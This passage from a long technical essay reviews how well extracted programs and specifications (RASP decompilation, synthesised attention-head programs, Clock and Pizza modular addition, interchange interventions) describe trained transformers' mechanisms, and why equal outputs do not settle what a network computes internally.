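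Writing out the full program before pruning would take too much memory, so the method prunes in rounds. It first prunes connections between whole components, then the separate paths through those connections, and finally the individual terms of the attention scores. Along the way, it tries to replace each multi-input MLP with a sum of newly fitted single-input MLPs, which are easier to read.

They then try to replace the learned parts with primitives, the named operations in their library. For an MLP, one candidate primitive keeps only the largest entry of its input. If no primitive works well enough, they keep the learned part. They push the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero and whole numbers, and inspect the remaining MLPs on sample inputs.

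### Copying a list and checking brackets

In one task, the network receives a list of numbers without repeats, then a separator, and has to reproduce the list and finish with an end marker. The extracted program has two steps of attention:

1. Every position fetches the token just before it and stores it as "previous".
2. Every position finds an earlier position whose "previous" equals its own token, and fetches the token there. That token is the output.

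Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14 and 23.

| Position | Token | Previous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | start marker |
| 2 | 23 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | separator | 9 |
| 6 | 14 | separator |
| 7 | 23 | 14 |

Position 7 holds 23. Only the third position has 23 as its "previous", and it holds 6, so the program outputs 6. After the final 9, the match is the separator. This adds nothing to the score of any ordinary token, so a fixed preference for the end marker determines the output. A special rule at the separator starts the copy. The two steps form an induction head, which theorists had already proposed as the mechanism for this task.

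The program also implies where the network should fail. In the list 14, 6, 14, 9, both 6 and 9 follow a 14, so step 2 would average the two instead of selecting one. The training data contained no such lists, so running the network on some would test the program.

The program for depth-4 brackets has four lines. The task uses one type of bracket with a maximum depth of four, and the network must output which symbols may come next at every position. The program averages all tokens so far with equal weights, applies a learned function to the result, and gets the answer from the output. The average contains the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is only one start marker, so its share among n tokens is 1/n, which supplies the length that McCann's network gets from its position information. After the start marker and "(()", the shares are 1/2 for opening brackets,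 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start marker. The difference between the two bracket shares equals the start marker's share, so the depth is 1.

Huang and colleagues inferred three rules from sample inputs and outputs of the learned function. An opening bracket may follow if the difference is less than four times the start marker's share, a closing bracket if the difference is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero. The 99% match they report is for the program that still contains the learned function, not for these rules. The rules define the language exactly, so on valid strings they would agree with the network whenever it is right, as would any other correct program. The network is always right up to 100 tokens and 98.3% of the time from 101 to 150.

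### What the 90% rule accepts

Huang and colleagues accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. The program and the transformer match if they make the same top prediction at every scored position or, for formal languages, if at every position they agree on which symbols may come next.

The rule allows the other 10% to fall anywhere. The test strings mostly have lengths spread evenly up to 150 tokens, so a program could fail on every string longer than 135 tokens and still pass. A program that gives one answer per position would be well above McCann's KL threshold if it made even one mistake in each of those strings.

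The rule also ignores how confident each prediction is. This matters here because Huang and colleagues multiply their primitive matrices by 10,000 to make the program's choices nearly absolute. In the copying program, the chosen number's logit is therefore about 10,000 above those of the other numbers. Suppose the network makes the same choice but leaves a probability of 0.0001 for the other numbers. KL(network‖program) is then about 0.0001 × 10,000, or 1 nat, which is ten thousand times McCann's threshold, even though the two always give the same answer. In McCann's direction, KL(program‖network), the divergence is only 0.0001.

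A program can also pass a strict KL threshold but fail the 90% rule if the network's top two probabilities are nearly equal. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 and the program reverses them, the divergence is only 8 × 10⁻⁶ nats, but the top predictions differ. This should be rare in tasks with one right answer, though it could happen when the task is to name the most frequent symbol and two symbols are almost tied.

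### Which networks yielded programs

Eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks had a network that generalised to longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues extracted a program for each of the eight. They extracted none for the other three tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had a network that generalised, and they extracted programs for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

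The largest reduction came from the task of naming the most frequent symbol. A network with one layer and four heads translates into 56 lines, and one with four layers into 16,201,616, a length calculated from a formula without writing out the program. Nearly all of that program's lines are select operations, because each head needs one for every pair of variables available to it. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens so far, use each symbol's share as its logit, and apply softmax.

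The next table gives match accuracy for the algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Layers | After pruning | With primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 1 | 98% | 99% |
| Most frequent symbol | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Majority of zeros and ones | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2 | 92% | 80% |
| Three interleaved majorities | 4 | 97% | 97% |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 90% | 92% |
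| Counting from one number to another | 2 | 94% | 86% |
| Sorting | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Copying, no repeated token | 2 | 92% | 94% |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 2 | 96% | 95% |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 4 | 97% | 98% |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 2 | 94% | 91% |

Two of the final programs, which are the versions printed for people to read, fall below the 90% threshold. Huang and colleagues still count these networks as successes because their pruned versions passed. For each of the two tasks, another network's final program meets the threshold.

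The figures for copying without repeats are also hard to reconcile. The final program is right on 100% of inputs and the network is right on at least 99% at every length, so their outputs should match on at least 99% of inputs. The reported match is 94%, so these figures probably come from different samples.

The nine programs for formal languages all match their transformers on at least 98% of inputs, but some of these languages are very easy. For the language of strings made only of ones, the program gives the same output for every input. In two other languages, the current symbol alone determines which symbols may come next, so the program needs no attention.

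To see how much depends on the training run, Huang and colleagues trained ten seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Seeds that generalised | Seeds with a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of zeros and ones | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
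| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Generalising and yielding a program were strongly but not perfectly linked. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 yielded a program, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

Different seeds often gave similar programs even when the pruned networks differed. The ten networks trained on the most-frequent-symbol task had seven different patterns of remaining connections but all gave the same program, because a program does not record which head performs each operation. In copying without repeated pairs, the program changed between step 3,300 and the end of a single training run, while accuracy barely changed. At step 3,300, the network matched the two most recent tokens separately and added the scores. By the end, it used an MLP to combine three tokens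 into a single code and matched those codes.

### Whether the networks contain these programs

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often "internally implement" simple RASP programs. Their method supports this better than a hand-written program that matched the network equally well would, because pruning starts from the network's own weights and mostly removes parts of it. For example, the copying program's two steps are what pruning left of two of the network's attention heads.

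However, the method also adds fitted constants for the connections it removes, new multipliers for normalisation, and new MLPs where it splits an old one. At the end, it trains the remaining matrices on the task's correct answers and uses agreement with the network only to decide when to stop. This could lead a program to give correct answers where the network makes errors.

Extraction fails for some networks, which suggests that the fitting cannot produce a program for every network, so a success is meaningful. Huang and colleagues took six networks that did poorly on long inputs but were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tried to extract programs that matched them on the short inputs only. This worked for three networks, but for the other three, replacing layer normalisation with a linear step already brought match accuracy close to zero.

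This experiment also gives a fairer picture of the link with generalisation. In the main tests, a program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so it had to reproduce the mistakes of a network that does not generalise. One counting network, for example, was right on all inputs of up to 50 tokens, 24% of those with 51 to 100 tokens, and none of the longer ones. If the three ranges are equally common, a correct program could match it on only about 41% of inputs. A short program was therefore likely to fail the main tests for these networks, whatever method the networks use on short inputs.

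A failed extraction does not show that a network lacks a short program. The method succeeded on brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, although the depth-3 network was right on every test input. There is no obvious reason why depth 3 alone would require a complicated algorithm. Huang and colleagues say that layer normalisation plays an important role in all five generalising formal-language networks that they could not decompile. They accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason. One of the five failures does fit a theoretical prediction that a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express that language. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues left normalisation intact and pruned only connections between whole components. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so normalisation is probably not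 the only obstacle.

Some of the successful programs are less readable than their length suggests. Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs, and the rest are learned. The five-line sorting program contains a learned MLP and a matrix with more than 22,500 entries, one for every pair of tokens. In the matrix, each number attends most to numbers slightly larger than itself. But as with the bracket rules, the researchers supplied this description themselves, and the program achieves its 90% match using the learned matrix and MLP, not the description.

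On the project's web page, *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues limit the claim to small models and simple tasks. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular jobs.

### Programs that imitate attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried a more limited kind of specification on language models. For each attention head, they recorded its attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the largest ones to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how much each token attends to every earlier one. It then had one chance to revise the function after seeing its best and worst results. This produced 1,664 programs,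 one for each head in four models, for about $150. The largest of the four, a version of Llama, has about 3 billion parameters.

These programs specify only which positions a head attends to. The network still computes what the head copies from those positions, and it keeps all its MLPs. In D-RASP terms, the programs replace only the `select` operations.

Hayes and colleagues score a program by the overlap between its attention weights Â and the head's own weights A:

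overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â), with both sums running over all pairs of tokens.

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the current one, and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Because each token's weights add up to one, the overlap equals (1 − t)/(1 + t), where t is the average total variation between the two sets of weights. An overlap of 70% means that about 18% of the attention is on the wrong tokens.

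The paper's main text gives mean overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for the larger Llama, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. These scores use whichever program in the whole collection best fits each head. When each head is matched with the program written for it, the means fall to 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, a program written for a different head was the best fit 99.9% of the time. This is probably because many heads share a few simple patterns. Many of GPT-2's heads, for example, attend mostly to the first token.

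Hayes and colleagues then replaced some heads' attention weights with those computed by the corresponding programs, starting with the best fits, and ran the models. They call this an interchange intervention, although that term usually means inserting a value from another input. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised average perplexity by 16% at best. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token, so a 16% increase adds log 1.16, or about 0.15 nats, to the loss per token.

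A rise of 0.15 nats in loss does not show how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's, so it should not be compared with a KL threshold. Extra loss averages the log ratio between the two models' probabilities over the tokens that actually occur, so it equals KL(original‖altered) only if the text follows the original model's probabilities. Suppose two words are equally common in some context, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the altered one gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have the same average loss, so the extra loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.081 nats.

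Comparing the programs with other replacements is more informative. When each head received a program from a different category, such as a grammatical pattern in place of a positional one, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. This is a weak baseline, because it did more harm than switching the heads off. The programs did better than switching heads off in GPT-2 and the larger Llama, whatever share of heads was changed. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had changed. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads with the best fits are mostly attention sinks, which attend to the first token and contribute little. A program that always attends to the first token would be a harder baseline to beat.

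The models also answered multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, and their scores did not fall significantly with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do, but the evidence is too weak to show that. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Removing the same heads also gave nearly the same scores until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Up to that point, the scores can't show whether a program captures a head's role or the head hardly matters for the answers.

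## Why equal outputs do not settle the mechanism

People who build specifications usually want to know how a network works, as well as what it outputs. Huang and colleagues had some evidence beyond matching outputs that their networks contain the extracted programs, because extraction started from the networks' weights. For a handwritten specification, the argument that the network works the same way has to rest on how closely the outputs match and how small the specification is.

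| Step | Support | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the network on the tested inputs | Direct measurement | Equal top answers can hide different probabilities |
| It would match on the remaining inputs | A random sample, or a proof | A sample covers only the distribution it came from |
| It is small | Its length in bits | The length depends on the language |
| So the network computes in the same way | None of the steps above | Another small program may give the same outputs |

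The first three steps are about outputs and length, but the conclusion is about intermediate quantities. It follows only if we add a premise, for example that only one small program produces these outputs, or that training always finds the smallest program that does. The first of these premises is false even for bracket depth, which more than one small program can compute.

### One counter or two

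One program for bracket depth keeps a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. Another gets the same depth by counting opening and closing brackets separately, then subtracting the closing count from the opening count at the end. Both can work with averages, as a transformer would, but whole numbers are easier to follow.

| Tokens so far | Running total | Opening brackets | Closing brackets | Difference |
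|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (( | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (() | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The one-counter program's running total always equals the difference between the two-counter program's counts, so the two programs give the same output on every string, including invalid ones. But if we run the two-counter program on "(()" and set its count of closing brackets to 0 just before the subtraction, the output becomes 2. The one-counter program has no such count, so we can't use it to predict the effect of this change.

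Changing the input can't replace this experiment, because both programs still give the same output. They output 3 if we turn the last bracket into an opening one, and 2 if we delete it. Both kinds of program also appear in research on trained networks. McCann's labels describe a single average of +1 and −1, while the program that Huang and colleagues extracted for depth-4 brackets keeps separate shares of opening and closing brackets. We could not tell from the depth outputs alone whether either network uses the other method.

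If two mechanisms always give the same outputs, testing more strings doesn't help us decide between them. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two mechanisms after a test are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the result was under one than under the other. Here that ratio is always 1, so each test leaves the odds unchanged.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It compares a mechanism for which a claim is true, such as "this network keeps a separate count of closing brackets", with the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. Let D be the KL divergence per trial between the two mechanisms' results, using the most informative trials the experiment allows. If D is zero, a rule that accepts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also accept it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many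 trials there are. If D is positive, establishing the claim with error rate α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. For the two bracket programs, D is zero in any experiment that only chooses strings and reads off depths.

He and colleagues also built two small networks that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. Each has four units that switch on and off with some randomness. In one network, every unit receives input from the other three, while in the other the units form a one-way chain. For every input, both networks have exactly the same output probabilities two steps later, so the KL divergence between their outputs is zero. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The outputs are equal only at that delay, and He and colleagues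 note that some other recording or intervention distinguishes the networks in every such pair they built.

### What a short program guarantees

The best case for smallness is a result from learning theory called the Occam bound. It applies when someone searches for a program that fits the network's answers, so that the match might be a product of the search. Suppose the program has L bits, in a language chosen before seeing the data, and agrees with the network on m independent inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which it disagrees is at most

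(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A program that disagrees with the transformer on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a probability below exp(−εm) of agreeing with it on all m sampled inputs. There are at most 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so the probability that at least one of them disagrees that often yet matches the whole sample is at most 2ᴸ exp(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

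With L = 200, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (138.6 + 3.0)/100,000, or about 0.0014. If the program had been fixed before the test, the ordinary sampling bound of 0.00003 would apply. The first bound is larger because it allows for a free choice among 2²⁰⁰ programs. For the 1,200-bit depth program, the bound is 0.0083. For a specification as large as the bracket network, at 1.7 million bits, the bound exceeds 1, so if someone searched among all specifications of that size, a perfect match on 100,000 inputs guarantees nothing about other inputs.

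A short program that passes a large test is therefore very likely to keep matching on new inputs from the same distribution. This supports the second step of the argument, but it can't support the conclusion, because the proof uses the network only as a source of answers. The proof would still hold if the answers came from a table or from a person counting brackets on paper. The bound also covers all programs of the given length at once. If the one-counter and two-counter programs both fit into L bits and both pass the test, they get the same guarantee.

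The shortest program that matches a transformer's outputs may not be its mechanism, because a program that is short on paper may be awkward for a network to implement. Multiplication, for example, takes one symbol in most programming languages, but a transformer's neurons can only approximate it. There is some evidence that training tends to find simple solutions, which would make the shortest matching program the most likely mechanism. All ten of the networks that Huang and colleagues trained to name the most frequent symbol yielded the same three-line program. But what training finds easy is an empirical question, and some results have been surprising.

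### Trained networks that reach the same answers differently

The cleanest examples are networks with no switching neurons, in which each layer only multiplies by a matrix. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix G,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so one can change the hidden layer continuously while the output stays the same on every input. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses networks of this kind and finds that solutions with the same outputs differ in their hidden representations and in their sensitivity to noise. For example, one network might store x in a hidden unit and output it unchanged, while another stores x/100 and multiplies by 100. An error of 0.1 in the hidden unit changes the first network's output by 0.1 and the other's by 10. Most people would say that both run the same algorithm at different scales, but a specification based on one would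 badly mispredict how the other responds to damage.

Transformers that predict with similar accuracy can have very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. Earlier researchers had found heads that attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, as a programmer would expect, since its type determines which closing bracket may come next. The new networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show this pattern. Across 40 seeds, the sum of squared differences between two networks' second-layer attention weights on a 16-token string averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for attention weights drawn at random.

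They also explain why so many attention patterns work. Assume that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and take any string that ends in a closing bracket. Inserting matched pairs earlier in the string doesn't change which bracket may come next. If each inserted pair made a net contribution to the second layer's attention output, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, and the network could no longer identify the last unmatched bracket. The contributions of the two brackets in a pair must therefore cancel if the network is to be correct at every length. Under some further conditions, cancellation is also sufficient, and it leaves the attention pattern largely unconstrained. Even a head that attends equally to all tokens can work, and networks restricted to such heads were more than 99% accurate.

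This result shows that many attention patterns are compatible with correct outputs, but also that we can infer something about the inside of the network if its outputs are correct at every length and we make an assumption about the architecture. The trained networks' outputs were not necessarily equal, since they could make mistakes on up to 3% of the test strings, and not necessarily the same ones. They also did much less well on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Networks that came closer to cancellation tended to do better on these longer strings, which revealed differences between the networks that were not visible on short strings.

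Training can also fail to find a known solution. In the MAJORITY task, a network must decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues gave a construction that solves it with one attention head, by giving every token equal weight and checking whether the average is above one half. Experiments from 2026 trained the smallest possible version of such a network on strings of 11 symbols. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, the networks from all ten seeds classified every 301-symbol test string correctly, but none had learned equal weights. Each token gave about three times as much weight to tokens of its own kind as to the others.

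A short calculation shows why the answers agree. With six ones and five zeros, equal weights give an average of 6/11, or 0.545. Under the learned weights, attention from the ones gives an average of 18/23 and attention from the zeros gives 6/21, for a mean of 0.557 over all eleven positions. Both results are above one half. The hand construction would therefore have perfect match accuracy as a specification of these networks, but it would be wrong about their attention. The difference is mild, since both methods average the inputs and compare the result with a threshold. The experiments also cover only a handful of tiny networks.

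More recent work has found that equally accurate networks can rely on different numbers of components. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, to compute parity, and all reached 100% accuracy. In each network they looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the parity. A group qualified if copying its values from a run on another string made the network answer in line with the copied parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In the same kind of test on three language models from one family, all at least 99.9% accurate at naming capital cities, the model with 1.5 billion weights needed two attention heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

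Networks with different counts may still use the same algorithm, because the count depends on the 90% cut-off and a small change in weights can move a network across it. With a cut-off of 95%, the count for one language model rose from two heads to three and returned to two during the second half of training. However, the different counts do refute any specification that assigns the same components to every network with the same accuracy.

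Even within one network, several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that perform the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

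### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example of two algorithms for one task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/59. There are two natural ways to compute the remainder from these points.

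The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out what time it will be in three hours. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Each possible answer c then gets the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line through the centre and the midpoint reveals the sum, and the network can read it off with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily. The midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre, however, so the signal is weak for such pairs. The logit is

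|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so it never changes which answer has the largest logit. But it can make the logits very small. If w = 2π/59 and the inputs are 29 apart, the factor is 0.027. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the Clock mechanism to a standard transformer and the Pizza mechanism to one with constant attention weights, though both networks were perfectly accurate. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a sharp transition from one type of network to the other. Such findings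 can inform how likely one considers each mechanism before any test.

These two networks give the same top answers but different output probabilities. Match accuracy would not distinguish them, but comparing their probabilities would, because the constant-attention network's confidence depends much more on the difference between its inputs. The example is therefore a stronger reason for caution about match accuracy than about KL divergence.

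Later work has questioned whether there were ever two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, re-examined the published networks and concluded that both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number below 35 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as about every fourth one, and only the correct answer is in all the sets.

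In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention step, where the two algorithms should differ. In both published networks, the inputs to a group of neurons that share a circle lie on the same flat disc, the shape expected from adding the two points. Two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity between constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

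Their evidence weakens the claim that the standard network multiplies, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the logit of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one, so the logit depends far more on a − b in the constant-attention network. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* still described Clock and Pizza as two algorithms, though it cited the work that unifies them.

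Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. The description "narrow the answer down with several circles" fits both networks, but the more detailed "multiply the cosines" may fit neither. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent, and links it to the similarity of the networks' internal representations. Under any criterion, a specification has to state which of its intermediate quantities are part of the claim, because otherwise it is unclear what a difference inside the network would refute.

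### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists had the same problem with computer models of the mind. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. The distinction is often associated with Zenon Pylyshyn, who discussed the computational view of the mind in *Computation and cognition* (1980). *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (Rosenberg and Mackintosh, 1974) had already discussed it. A perfect behavioural match establishes only weak equivalence.

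Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, lists three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Relative complexity concerns which problems take longer, since a person and a program that use the same method should be slow on the same ones. This evidence is little help with an ordinary transformer, which performs the same operations on all strings of a given length. Errors are more useful. After Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

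Psychologists could seldom observe intermediate states directly, which was central to a dispute about mental imagery. Some believed that people store images in a form like pictures, others that they store them as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not be used to decide between these views, because a claim about what people store predicts nothing until one adds a process that uses the stored information. With the right process, either kind of theory can make the same predictions as the other.

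Such a mimic is easy to construct if each state of one theory corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Let f translate pictures into statements, and let T update pictures. A system that stores statements can translate each one back into a picture, apply T, and translate the result into a statement, so it behaves like the picture system at every step. The two bracket programs are related in this way if the number of tokens n is also available. If d is the running total, there are (n + d)/2 opening brackets and (n − d)/2 closing ones. For "(()", these are 2 and 1.

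Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the options, but that only decisive physiological data could show whether the stored form was pictorial. Hayes-Roth replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and a separate criticism by Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

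Hayes-Roth's objection partly applies to transformers, because translating between representations takes computation and a network has a fixed number of layers. The architecture alone therefore rules out some mechanisms, such as passing a parity bit through more layers than the network has. It doesn't determine which of the two bracket programs a network uses, because converting between them takes only simple sums.

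*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further than Anderson, arguing that we can't use processing times and people's reports about their own thinking to decide between computational models of the mind unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. Researchers who study trained networks are better placed than psychologists were, because they can read and change every internal value.

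In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could be alike in all actual and possible behaviour and still differ in how they process information, and that this difference matters for whether their behaviour is intelligent. He imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one speaker comes across as an ordinary person. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and produces the next line. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows this.

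That dispute is about the meaning of intelligence. A claim about mechanism doesn't depend on its outcome, because looking up an answer and working it out are different processes on either view. The example does help to distinguish the size of the specification from the size of the network. A network could match a short specification and still be a lookup table, so ruling that out requires examining the network's own capacity. McCann's bracket network has too few weights to store a table of answers even for ten-token strings, so it must use some regularity in the task, though not necessarily the one in the specification.

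### What a failed match refutes

A mismatch supports a firmer conclusion than a match does. If a network carried out exactly the steps of a program, it would give the program's output. So a single string on which their outputs differ refutes the claim that the program describes the network completely and exactly, however many other strings they agree on.

A mismatch between a program's output and the network's rules out that program and every other program with the same outputs. For example, both bracket programs output 0 on ")(", where the right answer is 1. If the network outputs 1, its whole procedure can't be either program or a table of their answers.

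The mismatch does not show which step is wrong. The network might keep a running total and correct it elsewhere whenever it falls below zero, in which case most of the one-counter program would be right. The comparison may also be faulty, either because the program and the training labels define depth differently for invalid strings or because someone made a mistake turning the program's answers into probabilities. If the network gives the specified answer every time but misses a KL threshold, the test has refuted only the claim about the network's confidence.

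How much a mismatch counts against a claim also depends on how strong the claim is. A failure on ")(" does not refute the claim that the one-counter program matches the network on well-nested strings, because ")(" is not well-nested. If the claim is that the two agree on at least 99% of strings, a few failures are acceptable, but 30 in a random sample of 1,000 would be strong evidence against it, since that many would occur less than once in a million such samples if the claim were true. Almost any result is compatible with the claim that "the network roughly counts brackets", because it specifies no inputs or error rate.

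## Testing the specification's internal steps

The programs with one and two bracket counters agree on every string, but they respond differently if someone changes a counter partway through. So a specification that names its intermediate quantities predicts both the output for each input and what would happen if one of those quantities took a different value. Researchers can test the latter by changing the corresponding values inside the trained network.

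### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces an intermediate value computed on one input with the corresponding value from another. The tester runs the specification on two inputs, the base and the source, then runs it on the base again with one intermediate value copied from the source. The output of this last run is the specification's prediction. The tester then makes the corresponding swap in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the prediction.

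Take the task of adding one to a binary number, with the leading bit on the left. One specification works out each output bit in three steps:

1. Retrieve the input bit at the same position.
2. Set the carry to 1 if every bit further right is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The last position has nothing to its right, so its carry is always 1.
3. Output 1 if exactly one of the bit and the carry is 1 (their exclusive or, XOR), and 0 otherwise.

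On 0110, the carry into the third bit is 0 and the third output bit is 1. On 0111, the carry is 1. The last column shows what the specification predicts for 0110 if we replace its carry with the one from 0111.

| Position | Bit | Carry | Output | Output with the third carry from 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The swap changes the output from 0111 to 0101. A program that adds in longhand, working out each carry from the one to its right, gives the same output as the first program for every number, but a different output after this swap. A carry into the third bit, which is 1, causes a carry into the second, which is also 1, and that causes a carry into the first, so the output becomes 1001.

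To make the swap in a network, the tester has to know where the network stores the carry, and it is seldom in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for a direction r (a vector of length one) in the network's activity h. The swap replaces only the part of the activity that lies along r:

h(new) = h(base) + [r · h(source) − r · h(base)] r.

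Training adjusts r to make the network's outputs match the predictions as often as possible, and the tester then measures accuracy on new pairs. Because training maximises the same accuracy that the tester reports, a high score could come from adjusting r instead of from the network. Most objections to the method start from this possibility.

### A transformer that adds one

*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) applied this test to the three-step program above. Theorists had written the program to prove that a small transformer can do the task, using B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. Lu and colleagues turned the program into a causal model with three variables at each position: the retrieved bit, the carry and the output.

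Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 404,000 weights on numbers of 8 to 24 bits, using five seeds for each length. Each network saw half of the available numbers in training and got all the others right. They then searched for each variable at four points in the network, using a single direction each time. The table gives the accuracies for 16-bit numbers.

| Point in the network | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output |
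|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention step | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the first MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After the second attention step | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After the second MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable scores highest at the kind of component the program assigns it: attention for the retrieved bit, and an MLP for the carry and the output. At 24 bits the best scores are still 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96.

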